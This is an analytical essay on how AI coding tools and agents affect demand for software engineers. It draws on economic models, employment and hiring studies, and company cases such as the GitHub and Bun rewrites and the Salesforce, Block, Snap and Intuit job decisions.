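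This theory implies that autocomplete threatens engineers less than autonomous agents do. Autocomplete speeds up a task that engineers still do, and such technologies seldom reduce an industry's demand for labour, according to Acemoglu and Restrepo. A single firm with a fixed list of projects could still cut staff. Agents take over tasks, so their effect on demand for labour depends on how much they save and how much new work appears.

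### When one weak step spoils the rest

In May 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, argued that if AI automates 90% of a job, people will spend their time on the other 10%. At the extreme, an engineer who does only the last tenth of each project can finish ten times as many projects. With an $A$ of 10, the formula implies that the firm of 100 engineers would need 32 if the elasticity of demand is 0.5 and 316 if it is 1.5.

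*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) gives one reason why careful work could be very valuable. The title refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In Kremer's model, production takes many steps, and a mistake in any of them can ruin the product. If a release takes ten steps and people get each one right 95% of the time, about 60% of releases succeed. At 99% per step, about 90% do. Because small differences in care lead to large differences in output, the model predicts that pay rises steeply with skill and that the best workers work together.

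Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply this idea to a worker who divides her time among several essential tasks. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, sets out the mathematics. The job has $n$ tasks and the worker has $h$ hours. The quality of each task equals the hours she spends on it times her skill, $a$, and the value of the job is the product of all the qualities. If machines do $k$ of the tasks at quality $\theta$, she divides her hours among the rest, and the value becomes

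$$\theta^{k}\left(\frac{a\,h}{n-k}\right)^{n-k}.$$

Suppose an engineer spends 10 hours a week on each of four tasks: design, coding, review and release. Each task has a quality of 1, so the value of her work is also 1. If an agent takes over coding and does it equally well, she has 13.3 hours for each of the other three tasks. Their quality rises to 1.33, and the value of her work rises to $1.33^3$, or about 2.4. Her work would be worth as much as before even if the quality of the agent's code were only 0.42.

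The size of that gain depends on the assumption that a third more time makes a task a third better. Review probably doesn't work that way, since a reviewer tends to find the obvious faults first. If quality rose only with the square root of the hours, the value would still rise to about 1.5, a large gain that comes entirely from the tasks the tool doesn't do.

Gans and Goldfarb conclude that workers can earn more under partial automation, and that forecasts that just add up the automatable tasks in a job will overstate job losses. Automating one task also changes whether automating the next is profitable, so firms may adopt several tools at once after a long period of little change. An engineer could become steadily more valuable until an agent can do her last essential task well enough, and then quickly lose her job.

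The gain from partial automation also depends on where the saved hours go. If people put in the same effort at the later stages, the bottleneck that Demirer and colleagues describe keeps both $A$ and any change in headcount small. In Gans and Goldfarb's model, the worker instead moves her saved hours to those stages. A firm whose engineers use the time to write more code should expect both $A$ and any change in headcount to stay small.

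The complementarity argument predicts that engineers will be worth more, but demand still determines how many of them the firm employs.

Imas adds that jobs with few tasks are at greater risk. A firm that can automate one task for $10 million gains far more if that task is the last one in a job than if 19 others remain, because automating the last task lets it stop paying the worker. By this argument, someone who only runs manual tests is at greater risk than an engineer who also designs features and handles failures.

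### Whether AI removes the hard part or the easy part

Automation also changes who is qualified for a job. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) compares two groups of American office workers whose routine tasks computers took over between 1980 and 2018. Accounting clerks lost their simpler tasks, such as filing and basic arithmetic, and kept the problem-solving. Their pay rose by 39% while their employment fell by 32%. Inventory clerks lost their harder tasks, such as tracking stock and calculating prices, and kept the counting and shelving. Their pay fell by 13%, but employment grew by 175% because more people could do the job.

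The same pattern held across 303 occupations in pay and employment relative to the rest of the economy. The number of tasks had a separate effect, and occupations that lost tasks tended to shrink. The skill that the remaining work requires and the amount of that work can therefore push employment in opposite directions.

In Autor and Thompson's view, basic coding is easy work for a senior engineer but expert work for a junior one. If agents take it over, a senior engineer spends more time on design and judgement, so her job becomes harder on average. The theory predicts that fewer people will qualify for senior jobs and that those jobs will pay more. A junior engineer's job loses its most skilled part, so more people could do it and it would pay less.

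The prediction for juniors is the less certain of the two. The theory assumes that people in the same occupation must still do the remaining tasks. A retailer might instead give those tasks to its senior engineers, or to agents, and stop hiring juniors. The formal model in *Expertise* (2025) also assumes a demand elasticity above 1. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that employment of accounting clerks may instead have fallen because productivity rose faster than demand for their work.

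Firms can also change how they divide work into jobs. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans expects software firms to split oversight of the tools, work with clients and technical execution into separate roles. If that happens, counts of "software engineers" may fall while the same people do similar work under other titles.

He also describes an engineer who uses the hours saved on documentation and debugging to refine a tool she enjoys working on. Her job is better, but her pay and title stay the same. If the refinements are worth little to the firm, the saved time leads to neither more useful software nor a smaller staff.

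### Why hiring slows before layoffs begin

A firm that needs only 90 of its 100 engineers may still be slow to reduce their number. It has to pay severance to those it lays off, and each person who leaves takes knowledge that nobody has written down, such as why the delivery code treats gift orders differently. The firm can avoid severance by not replacing people who leave on their own.

Whether waiting is cheaper depends on how many engineers leave each year and on the costs of employment, severance and hiring. Suppose ten of the retailer's engineers leave every year, severance costs $50,000 a person, and recruiting and training a replacement costs $75,000. With a hiring freeze, headcount falls to 90 over the year. The retailer employs an average of five more people than it needs, which costs $1 million, although they can do some useful work. If it lays off ten people at once, it pays $500,000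 in severance and then $750,000 to replace the ten who leave later. The freeze is cheaper by $250,000.

For a large cut, however, layoffs cost less than waiting for engineers to leave. Reducing the staff by 30 through departures alone takes three years and costs $9 million in pay for engineers the firm doesn't need. Layoffs cost $1.5 million in severance, or $3.75 million in total if the firm then has to replace ten people a year for three years. Modest gains in output per engineer should therefore reduce job openings first, and layoffs become more likely when the gains are large or demand is falling.

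A hiring freeze is also easier to undo than layoffs. A manager who isn't sure whether the tools raise output per engineer by 5% or 25% can resume hiring if the gain disappoints, whereas a laid-off engineer may not come back. But the firm doesn't choose who leaves during a freeze, and may lose the only person who understands its payment system.

Some evidence supports this order of events. Raymond and Dillon found that firms which adopted Copilot after a scheduled contract review hired fewer technical staff, with no detectable change in departures. In *Displacement Is Endogenous*'s simulation, at a demand elasticity of 1.5, reduced hiring accounted for 13.0 of the 21.6 jobs that people lost and layoffs for 8.6. At an elasticity of 2, however, layoffs accounted for the larger share.

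Because of these frictions, a stable headcount a year after adoption is weak evidence of how many engineers the firm will eventually want. Growth can be delayed too, since a firm that wants 11 more engineers has to find them, interview them and teach them its systems.

### When the AI bill competes with salaries

Paying for the tools can also lead a firm to employ fewer engineers. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) puts the cost per developer at $100–250 a month for moderate use and $500–2,000 a month for heavy use of agents, or $6,000–24,000 a year for heavy use.

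Suppose the retailer's $20 million has to cover both salaries and AI tools. The number of engineers it can employ is

$$N=\frac{\text{budget}}{\text{pay}+\text{tool cost}}.$$

If the tools cost $24,000 a year per engineer, the retailer can afford 89 engineers instead of 100, even if the tools do nothing useful. In that case it produces 11% less software, because the tools do none of the work of the 11 engineers it no longer has.

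If the tools raise each engineer's output by 24%, the 89 who remain produce about 10% more software than the original 100 did. But the retailer might have reached a similar headcount even if the tools had failed, so an observer needs to know what happened to output as well as staff numbers to tell the two cases apart. There is still no good measure of how often AI spending displaces salaries in this way.

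The bill matters less if the money comes from somewhere else, such as a budget for outside contractors, or if the firm raises its engineering budget because the tools pay for themselves. It matters more when a firm commits to a large AI contract before it knows what the gain will be. The tools also take up engineers' time, which reduces $A$ but doesn't appear on the AI bill. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* estimates that writing the specification for a medium-sized feature takes 45–90 minutes.

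### When augmentation raises or lowers headcount

| Headcount | Conditions | Example, starting from 100 engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | The firm has many projects worth slightly less than they used to cost, engineers are most of the cost, and people do the extra work | 121, with ten more projects worth building |
| Level | The engineering budget is fixed and the firm pays for the tools separately, or little of the extra code becomes finished software | 100, with 24% more software |
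| Lower | The firm wants little more software, or agents do most of the extra work | 85, with one more project worth building |
| Lower, even if the tools don't help | The tools' cost comes out of a fixed budget for salaries | 89, with tools at $24,000 per engineer |

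## What has happened to engineering jobs and hiring

Firms that bought AI coding tools have since hired fewer junior engineers, but researchers have found no clear fall in the total number of engineers they employ. Neither finding is settled, because since 2022 interest rates have also risen, a hiring boom has ended and US tax law has changed. Some studies separate the effects of AI from these changes much better than others do.

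### Headcount after firms adopt agents

Chen and Stratton compared employment at the firms in the Jellyfish data before and after the firms adopted agents. They counted total staff from LinkedIn profiles and engineers from activity on Jellyfish's platform. Neither count changed detectably. The estimates rule out falls of more than 2.9% in total staff and 13.8% in engineers.

The study can't rule out that agents led firms to lose an average of 13 out of every 100 engineers. If agents let each engineer finish 12% more work and a firm wanted no more software than before, it would need 11% fewer engineers, a fall the study also can't rule out. If each engineer finished 23% more work, matching the rise in pull requests, the firm would need 19% fewer engineers, and the study can rule out an average fall of that size.

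The tighter limit of 2.9% on total staff adds little information about engineers, because they are often a small part of the workforce. If they make up a tenth of it, losing 13.8% of them lowers total staff by only 1.4%. The 2.9% limit adds information about engineers only if they make up more than a fifth of the staff.

The data also end in March 2026, about a year after supervised agents became widely available, so a firm that shrinks by not replacing people who leave would have had little time to shrink. The result is good evidence that agents did not quickly lead to mass layoffs of engineers at these firms, but weak evidence about a gradual decline in engineering jobs.

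### Hiring after firms bought Copilot

AI coding tools should affect hiring sooner than headcount. Raymond and Dillon studied hiring at 5,425 large firms from January 2021 to June 2025, using GitHub's sales records and LinkedIn work histories. All the firms already paid for GitHub Enterprise, a service for managing code, and 62% had bought Copilot by the end of the study period.

After buying Copilot, firms employed 1.8% more software engineers than a simple comparison with other firms would predict, but this figure is misleading because the buyers were already growing faster. Their headcount rose by 10.3% from 2021 to 2022, compared with 5.0% at firms that never bought it.

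The researchers therefore used the dates when firms were due to review their GitHub contracts. Firms had fixed these dates before the business version of Copilot went on sale in January 2023, and each review gave GitHub a chance to sell it to them. A firm with a review in March 2023 was likely to get Copilot earlier than a similar firm with a review in December, for reasons unrelated to its need for engineers.

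Within 12 months, a review raised the share of firms with Copilot by 19.3 percentage points and lowered the logarithm of technical hiring by 0.087, or about 8%. If reviews affected hiring only through Copilot, the whole drop comes from the firms that bought it because of the review:

$$\frac{-0.087}{0.193}\approx-0.45,\qquad e^{-0.45}\approx0.64.$$

Those firms hired an estimated 36% fewer technical staff than they otherwise would have. Dividing by 0.193 also makes the random error about five times as large, so the 95% interval runs from 3% to 65%, which leaves the size of the effect uncertain even though its direction is fairly secure.

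The drop was in jobs that involve a lot of coding. Hiring of software engineers fell by 35% (interval 0.4% to 67%), and hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 45% (interval 1% to 85%). Hiring for systems and infrastructure work did not change detectably, nor did hiring of junior systems engineers. Across technical jobs, hiring fell more where the work involved more coding, and being junior made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for the amount of coding. Juniors may therefore have lost out because of the tasks firms give them rather than their inexperience.

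Raymond and Dillon found no detectable change in departures, or in technical headcount after 12 months. A large drop in hiring can take time to show up in headcount. Before Copilot, the average firm in the sample hired 2.46% of its workforce each month and lost 1.80%, so it grew by about 8% a year. If technical staff were hired and left at the same rates, a 36% drop in hiring would lower the monthly hiring rate to 1.57%, and the technical staff would shrink by about 3% a year. Many firms bought Copilot partway through the 12 months, so the drop in hiring would have had even less time to affect headcount.

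These effects date mainly from 2023 and 2024, when Copilot offered suggestions and chat. They don't show what agents have done since.

### Junior jobs at firms that adopt generative AI

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) covers many more firms but measures adoption more crudely. The May 2026 version uses US résumés and job adverts from 281,111 firms, with employment data from 2015 to March 2025. It counts a firm as an adopter if the firm advertised at least one job for someone to build generative AI into its work, as 10,433 did. The study covers all occupations, though about half the adopters are in information or professional services.

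Junior employment followed the same trend at firms that adopted AI and at other firms until late 2022. Six quarters later, it was about 9% lower at adopters relative to the other firms, while senior employment continued on its earlier path. Comparing juniors with seniors in the same firm and quarter, which removes the effect of any shock that hit the whole firm, gave about the same gap.

Slower hiring explains the decline. After 2022, adopters hired 4.0 fewer juniors per quarter relative to other firms (the standard error implies an interval of 3.6 to 4.4). Departures also fell, by 1.1 per quarter. Adopters are about five times as large as other firms and hired roughly 15 juniors per quarter, so their drop in hiring is closer to 25%. Hosseini and Lichtinger put it at about 80% because they divide by the average for all firms, five junior hires per quarter.

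The timing is a problem for the study because the decline began in the first quarter of 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared and before most of the adopters had advertised their first AI job. The researchers suggest that firms stopped hiring for work they expected AI to take over soon, but they cannot test this with their data.

The study also measured each firm's change from the date of its first advert for an AI job. Junior employment started to fall about two quarters after the advert and was 8% lower after eight quarters, with no significant difference beforehand. This is better evidence about adoption, but it is hard to reconcile with the 9% fall among adopters as a group by mid-2024, because several thousand of them had not yet advertised an AI job by then. Expectations about AI, or something unrelated to it, must account for part of the early decline.

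### Young workers in payroll records

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses monthly records from the payroll company ADP. The August 2026 version follows a fixed set of firms that together employ 3.5 to 5 million people, from January 2021 to June 2026. The records don't show which firms use AI, so the researchers rank occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with.

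From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of 22–25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young workers' employment in the more exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others. There is no comparable gap for experienced workers.

News reports often give a smaller figure, such as the 16% decline quoted in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). That number comes from the previous version, in which Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) adjusted for shocks to individual firms. Under the new method, the gap was 15% in July 2025 and grew by four percentage points over the next 11 months.

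The cause is again less hiring. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs, and the drop was as large or larger where AI exposure was highest. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a Californian study that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates.

The decline in young workers' employment was largest in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to AI, and employment did not show the same decline where people mostly use AI to help with their own work. This fits the distinction between replacing tasks and augmenting workers, though the usage data come from only one AI model, Claude.

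Base pay has changed little, though young software developers' pay grew somewhat faster than older developers' for a time after ChatGPT's release. In Autor and Thompson's theory, pay can rise when AI takes over the simpler part of a job and fall when it takes over the more expert part. But young developers' average pay may have risen simply because firms stopped hiring their lowest-paid juniors.

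Only part of this evidence is about engineers. Young software developers are among the groups that lost jobs, but the overall gap is almost the same when computer occupations are excluded.

### Studies that find little effect

National surveys show a much smaller employment gap between young workers in the most and least exposed occupations than the ADP data do. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind the least exposed fifth by 13.2 percentage points in the ADP sample, but by 2.2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey. The interval for the Census estimate runs from a 5.5-point shortfall to a 1.1-point lead. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that the size of the gap may be specific to their ADP sample, which overrepresents large firms.

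The disagreement is mostly about education, health and public administration. In professional, information and financial services, where many software engineers work, the gap was 23.1 points in the payroll data and 21.3 in the survey. The survey's interval is wide, from 7.2 to 35.3 points, but excludes zero.

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) found that chatbots had no detectable effect on earnings or hours in Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed workers in 11 exposed occupations, including software development, in 2023 and 2024, and linked the answers to official records. They could rule out average changes of more than about 2%.

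The Danish findings are strong evidence that chatbots did not quickly harm people who already had jobs. The American studies also find little change for established staff. But the earnings and hours of existing workers are little help in judging the effect on graduates who weren't hired, and the Danish surveys were done before coding agents spread.

### How well the studies exclude other explanations

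Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released, and made it more expensive for firms to invest in new projects. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked whether higher rates, or differences between occupations other than AI exposure, could explain the payroll results. The table compares employment growth among 22–25-year-olds in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, using firms with records back to 2018. The intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

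| Differences between occupations taken into account | Gap, percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −26 to −10 |
| Working from home | −15.2 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19 to +3 |

Accounting for sensitivity to interest rates makes almost no difference, although the measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that when rates rose unexpectedly before 2022, junior employment fell no more at the firms that later adopted AI than at other firms. The gap in the payroll data also kept growing after rates had stabilised and started to fall.

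Adjusting for education matters much more. It halves the gap, and the remainder could be due to chance. Graduates may have fared badly in recent years for reasons other than AI, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic. But AI may be best at what people learn in formal education, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. The payroll data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

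The hiring boom of 2020–2022 is an alternative to AI as an explanation for the later slump in hiring, and a particularly serious one for engineers. Developer job adverts on Indeed more than doubled during the boom, and adverts in no other field did so, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Software engineering job openings hit five-year low?* (2025). An Indeed economist quoted by CIO Dive attributes part of the slump in tech hiring to firms having hired too many people.

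Across all exposed occupations, the boom explains less than half of the fall in young workers' employment. In the most exposed fifth of occupations, their employment rose by 13 points relative to the least exposed until mid-2020, then fell by 30. The first 13 points of the fall returned it to its 2018–2019 level, and the other 17 took it below that level. But software had a bigger boom than most fields, so more of its slump could be a return to normal.

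A tax change in 2022 stopped US firms from deducting the full cost of developing software in the year they paid it, which made engineers more expensive in the short run. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that the gap persists when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations. The tax change therefore cannot explain the decline in other office jobs, but it could still have reduced hiring of engineers.

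The effect of AI is also hard to separate from that of offshoring. Young workers also lost ground in exposed jobs that people cannot do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist, which are hard to move abroad. But code is easy to write from anywhere, so offshoring may still explain some of the loss in engineering jobs. Hosseini and Lichtinger count only US positions, so a firm that adopted AI and moved its junior posts to another country would look the same as one that gave the work to AI.

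Raymond and Dillon's study is the best protected against all these explanations, because higher interest rates, the end of the boom, the tax change and cheaper engineers abroad affected firms whether their GitHub review fell in March or December. The main remaining risk is that the review itself made firms more careful about adding engineers, for example by showing them how much each GitHub user cost. If so, hiring of systems engineers, who also use GitHub, should probably have fallen too, but it did not detectably fall.

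The study with the strongest design also finds a drop in junior hiring, but its estimate has a very wide interval and it covers an older tool. The larger datasets give more precise estimates but cannot separate AI's effect from other causes. Together, these sources make it likely that AI tools have reduced the hiring of junior engineers, but they don't show by how much.

### Official counts and job adverts in 2026

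No official series counts in-house engineers separately. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* reports that 1,905,400 people in the US held these jobs in 2025 and projects 10% growth by 2035. Wagedex (2026), a site that republishes the figures, dates the projection to 27 August 2026, after agents were in wide use. As a forecast, it is not evidence of what AI has already done.

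Employment in the computer systems design industry was almost flat between December 2025 and May 2026. FRED's *Computer Systems Design and Related Services Employment Statistics* (2026) gives 2,380,600 people in December and 2,368,900 in April, and CompTIA's *Tech Jobs Report* (2026) gives 2,373,900 for May. These monthly figures count workers by industry instead of occupation, and the industry consists largely of outside suppliers. They therefore include the suppliers' sales staff and leave out engineers at banks and retailers.

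*AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026), by two Federal Reserve economists, uses the government's monthly household survey to track jobs that involve a lot of programming. Growth in these jobs slowed sharply after ChatGPT's release, and the slowdown was not due to coders working in struggling industries. Something specific to coders happened at about that time. It could have been AI, but the tax change and the end of the boom also affected coders more than most people.

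Job adverts for software developers have recovered somewhat since early 2025. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, found that US developer adverts on the site rose by almost 15% between the launch of Claude Code on 24 February 2025 and mid-2026, while adverts for all jobs fell by 7%. Developer adverts were still 27.5% below their February 2020 level. Poleg reports in *Software development job postings vs. all jobs* that they remained much weaker than adverts overall in mid-August 2026.

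The size of the recovery depends on the starting date. The index was still falling on 7 February 2025, when it stood at 66.0, with February 2020 as 100, according to FRED's *Software Development Job Postings on Indeed in the United States* (2026). From that day to mid-2026, it rose about 10%. Adverts had more than doubled at the peak of the boom, so they are now at little more than a third of that peak.

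Still, the recovery began just as agents arrived, which is hard to square with the idea that better tools simply reduce demand for engineers. Firms may want more software now that it is cheaper to make, or the slump may just have ended. Job adverts are also an imperfect measure of hiring. AI makes them easier to write, and research cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggests that employers then advertise more jobs they are less serious about filling.

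Indeed Hiring Lab found that senior roles accounted for 71% of the increase in developer adverts between May 2025 and May 2026, and jobs with AI in the title for 37% (some adverts belong to both groups). This suggests juniors have gained little from the recovery. The evidence of a shift towards senior staff is limited, however, because Indeed Hiring Lab did not give the senior share of adverts before the recovery.

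### How the total can hold while junior hiring falls

In the ADP data, 22–25-year-olds make up less than a tenth of employees. If 100 of an occupation's 1,000 workers are that young, an 11% fall in their employment removes 11 jobs, and employment among the other 900 needs to grow by only 1.2% to make up for it. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4% across all ages, slightly less than the 6% for all jobs.

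A firm can also change whom it hires without changing how many. Suppose ten of the online retailer's 100 engineers leave each year, and it used to replace them with five juniors and five experienced engineers. If it now hires two juniors and eight experienced engineers, its junior hiring has fallen by 60%, but it still has 100 engineers.

Firms cannot all do this at once, because the experienced engineers the retailer hires mostly come from other firms. Across the industry, the total can hold steady for a few years for other reasons. Payroll records show that people in every age group have been leaving their jobs less often since 2022, so firms have fewer posts to fill. Juniors hired before the slowdown are also still gaining experience and moving into senior jobs.

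### Where future senior engineers will come from

That second source shrinks after a delay. In a hypothetical industry with 20 junior and 80 senior engineers, the numbers stay constant if firms hire five juniors a year, each becomes senior after four years, and five seniors a year retire or change occupation.

If firms cut hiring to three juniors a year, the industry still has 80 seniors for the first four years, because the people being promoted were hired before the cut. The number of juniors falls from 20 to 12 over those years. From the fifth year, only three people a year become senior while five leave, so after ten years there are 68 seniors, 15% fewer. Raising junior hiring again in the fifth year would not produce more seniors until the ninth.

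AI tools might help juniors learn faster, but this would not close the gap. If they became senior after three years instead of four, the industry would get one group of seniors a year early, but after that it would still get only three new seniors a year.

Whether 68 senior engineers would be too few depends on what agents can do by then. If agents take over much of senior engineers' work, firms may not need the other 12. If people still have to design systems, review code and handle failures, firms would have to compete for fewer experienced engineers, whose pay should rise.

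A single firm has little reason to train junior engineers. It pays for a junior's training and for the time senior colleagues spend checking her work, but a competitor can hire her once she is skilled. Each firm can save money by leaving the training to others, even if all of them will need experienced engineers later. Cheaper code makes this worse because the simple fixes juniors used to learn on no longer help pay for their training.

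Hosseini and Lichtinger note that the decline in junior jobs could be temporary if firms have overestimated what AI can do. Even then, the people firms did not hire from 2023 onwards would have missed years of experience. Some may have found engineering jobs at firms that did not buy the tools, in which case the industry has lost less than the figures for adopting firms imply. Raymond and Dillon say their study leaves open what happened to these people.

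## What companies did with the gains

Employment data can show that hiring fell, but rarely why a particular firm cut back. Companies give reasons, but they choose which results to publish, and they write for investors, customers and recruits. A useful account would cover what the company says AI did, what it measured, how many engineers it employed before and after, and what else was happening to the business. Published cases often describe a project in detail but omit the number of engineers.

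### Large rewrites at GitHub and Bun

A rewrite replaces a working program with a new one that does the same job, usually in another programming language. Engineers have long been wary of rewrites. In 2000 the programmer Joel Spolsky called Netscape's decision to rewrite its code from scratch the worst strategic mistake a software company could make. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, a 2026 article in the newsletter Engineer's Codex, lists recent rewrites at Shopify, X, Discord, GitHub and Bun, and argues that AI has changed the economics of rewrites.

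GitHub moved the software that runs its Copilot agent from TypeScript to Rust. *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) reports that the move took about 14.5 weeks and cost roughly $120,000 in tokens, and that agents wrote most of the 800,000-plus lines. In GitHub's own benchmarks, the new version runs at least three times as fast as the old one.

Stephen Toub led the project, which GitHub advertised as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents", but teammates reviewed the work and built the parts that connect the runtime to other programs. Jovanović adds that nobody read all 800,000 lines. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the team made the change in 128 pull requests and kept releasing new versions throughout. The pull requests averaged more than 6,000 lines each, compared with 72 in DX's data, so automated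 tests must have done much of the checking.

If the engineer who led the project cost GitHub $200,000 a year, 14.5 weeks of their time cost about $56,000, and GitHub's AI bill was about twice that.

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript software and has over 22 million downloads a month. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), by Bun's creator, describes an even faster rewrite. Bun was 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers have to free memory themselves, and mistakes in doing so kept causing crashes and leaks. Rust catches many of these mistakes before the program runs.

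Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate each pattern in the old code, then tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. At the busiest point, 64 copies of Claude were working at once. Two other copies checked each change, seeing only the change and instructions to assume it was wrong. Bun's existing tests, which included over a million individual checks, were written in a third language, so they worked on both versions. Sumner merged the new code after 11 days, once every test passed. The rewrite introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed, and removed 128 that were in the old version.

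### Whether anyone would have done this work by hand

Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year for the rewrite, with no time for new features or security fixes. "We never would've done that," he writes. The team had been planning stricter coding rules instead. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, Toub (2026) likewise says a rewrite of this size "wasn't affordable before agents".

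Both men work for companies that sell the tools they used. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner had a pre-release version of Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Nobody can check what either team would have done without agents. Still, their claims are plausible, because experienced engineers advised against large rewrites long before AI coding tools existed.

Bun's rewrite also fits the earlier account, in which firms build more when software gets cheaper. Three engineers at $200,000 each would have cost $600,000, while Sumner puts the AI bill at about $165,000 at list prices. If the rewrite was worth $400,000 to Bun's owner, it was worth doing only with the tools. The delay from doing it without them may have mattered more than the money, since a year without improvements could have driven users to a competitor.

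The $165,000 covers costs only up to the merge, so it excludes the 11 rounds of AI security review that followed. It also excludes Sumner's own time. Willison (2026) points out that people who work at Anthropic don't have to pay for their tokens. Another firm would have had to pay for them from a budget that might also fund engineers.

If the alternative was to do nothing, the agents didn't replace anyone's paid work during the rewrite. They may replace some later, because Bun's engineers used to fix memory faults one at a time and will spend fewer hours on repairs if Rust prevents most of them. Neither Sumner's account nor Jovanović's describes any change in the number of engineers.

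These projects also suited agents unusually well because each began with a working program, so the team could test whether the new version behaved like the old one. A team designing a new product has no existing version to compare against. The size of the gain also depends heavily on how it is measured. The Bun rewrite added over a million lines but was meant to leave its features unchanged. Claude Code started 10% faster on Linux after switching to the new version, but "barely anyone noticed", which Sumner counts as a success.

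### Firms outside the software industry

Most of the well-known cases are companies that sell software, and often AI. Adidas is one of the few named exceptions. Its pilot teams' delivery of code and features rose 20–30% where feedback was fast. The best figures for banks, retailers and manufacturers as groups come from BCG's *State of GenAI across SDLC* (2025), a November 2025 survey of about 500 technology leaders.

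| Industry | Respondents | Reported a productivity gain above 10% | Above 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology, media and telecoms | 137 | 72% | 17% |
| Financial institutions | 126 | 71% | 11% |
| Consumer companies | 51 | 79% | 12% |
| Industrial goods | 45 | 76% | 7% |

The similar results suggest that the gains extend beyond technology companies. But the gain for a whole department would be smaller, because the question was about engineers who use AI at least 20 times a day. Fewer than half the firms could measure the effect with confidence, so many of these answers are guesses. BCG, a consultancy that advises firms on adopting AI, also left out companies with no plans to use it.

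BCG found that 76% of firms were adjusting how they allocate developers. That could mean moving developers from maintenance to new products, or needing fewer developers.

### Salesforce's decision not to add engineers

Tech Times' *Salesforce Will Not Hire More Software Engineers Next Year* (2026) reports that Marc Benioff, chief executive of the customer-management software company Salesforce, ruled out adding software engineers in the coming year because AI had raised engineering productivity by more than 30%.

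Salesforce's main example is a migration, in which engineers move an existing system to a new technical foundation. A team expected to need 231 days to move 33 endpoints, the points where other programs connect to Salesforce's system. With Claude Code, the work took 13 days, and Salesforce says it passed its tests and caused fewer incidents than a traditional migration. The engineers wrote the rules and built examples for the agent to copy. The agent then repeated a cycle of building, fixing and checking, and the engineers reviewed the results.

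The 13 days are a measurement, but the 231 days are a forecast for work that nobody did by hand. Even if the forecast was right, an 18-fold gain on one project says little about the whole department. Let $m$ be the share of engineers' time that goes on work of this kind. For faster migrations alone to raise total output by 30%, the time they save has to equal the time that a 30% gain would save:

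$$m\left(1-\frac{13}{231}\right)=1-\frac{1}{1.3},\qquad m\approx 24\%.$$

For such migrations to raise total output by 30%, engineers would have to spend about a quarter of their time on them. If they spent 5%, total output would rise by about 5%. The 30% figure therefore needs separate evidence, starting with whether it refers to lines of code, pull requests or finished features.

Benioff's statement about "not adding" engineers also leaves the effect on headcount unclear, because it would be true whether Salesforce hired a replacement for every engineer who left or for none of them. Tech Times gives no count of Salesforce's engineers before or after, so the case is evidence only of what the company intended.

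Salesforce may have had other reasons too. Tech Times notes that some of the slower hiring that firms attribute to AI may reflect ordinary caution after years of rapid growth. Salesforce also sells AI agents to other businesses, and reporting its own productivity gains helps advertise them.

### Layoffs at Block, Snap and Intuit

Three companies made large job cuts in early 2026 that the press or their own executives linked to AI: Block, which makes the payment apps Cash App and Square; Snap, which makes Snapchat; and Intuit, which sells tax and accounting software. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* compares each company's explanation with other reporting.

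| Company | Jobs cut | Company's explanation | Evidence it offered about AI | What else was going on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block, February | 4,000 | AI allows "smaller and flatter teams" | Better AI models since late 2025 | Headcount had more than tripled in the pandemic, and the company was under financial pressure |
| Snap, April | About 1,000 | Mainly AI | AI generated 65% of new code | An activist investor was demanding cuts; the company had lost money every full year since 2017 |
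| Intuit, May | About 3,000 | "None of it had to do with AI" | None, since it denied the link | The company had too many management layers, and it announced deals with Anthropic and OpenAI alongside the cuts |

The totals cover all kinds of staff, and the essay doesn't include a separate count of engineers, so the totals are a poor guide to engineering jobs even if every explanation is accurate.

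Financial pressure explains why Block and Snap wanted to save money, but it doesn't rule out a role for AI. A struggling company may cut more deeply if its managers believe that agents will cover the missing work. It matters more whether that belief was correct. Naoko Takeda, a data scientist on the Cash App team, wrote that she had seen "very limited gains in productivity" from AI at Block. She had little reason to protect the company, since she quit despite being offered a 75% raise to stay. But she was one employee, and neither her impression nor that of Jack Dorsey, the founder who ordered the cuts, is a measurement.

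Snap's 65% is the share of code that AI writes, and a firm can reach that figure without needing fewer engineers. The essay also points out that 150 of the cuts were in a range of roles in the augmented-reality division, whereas AI should have affected programmers throughout the company. That is a good reason to doubt that AI explains those 150 cuts, but it doesn't apply to the other 850 or so.
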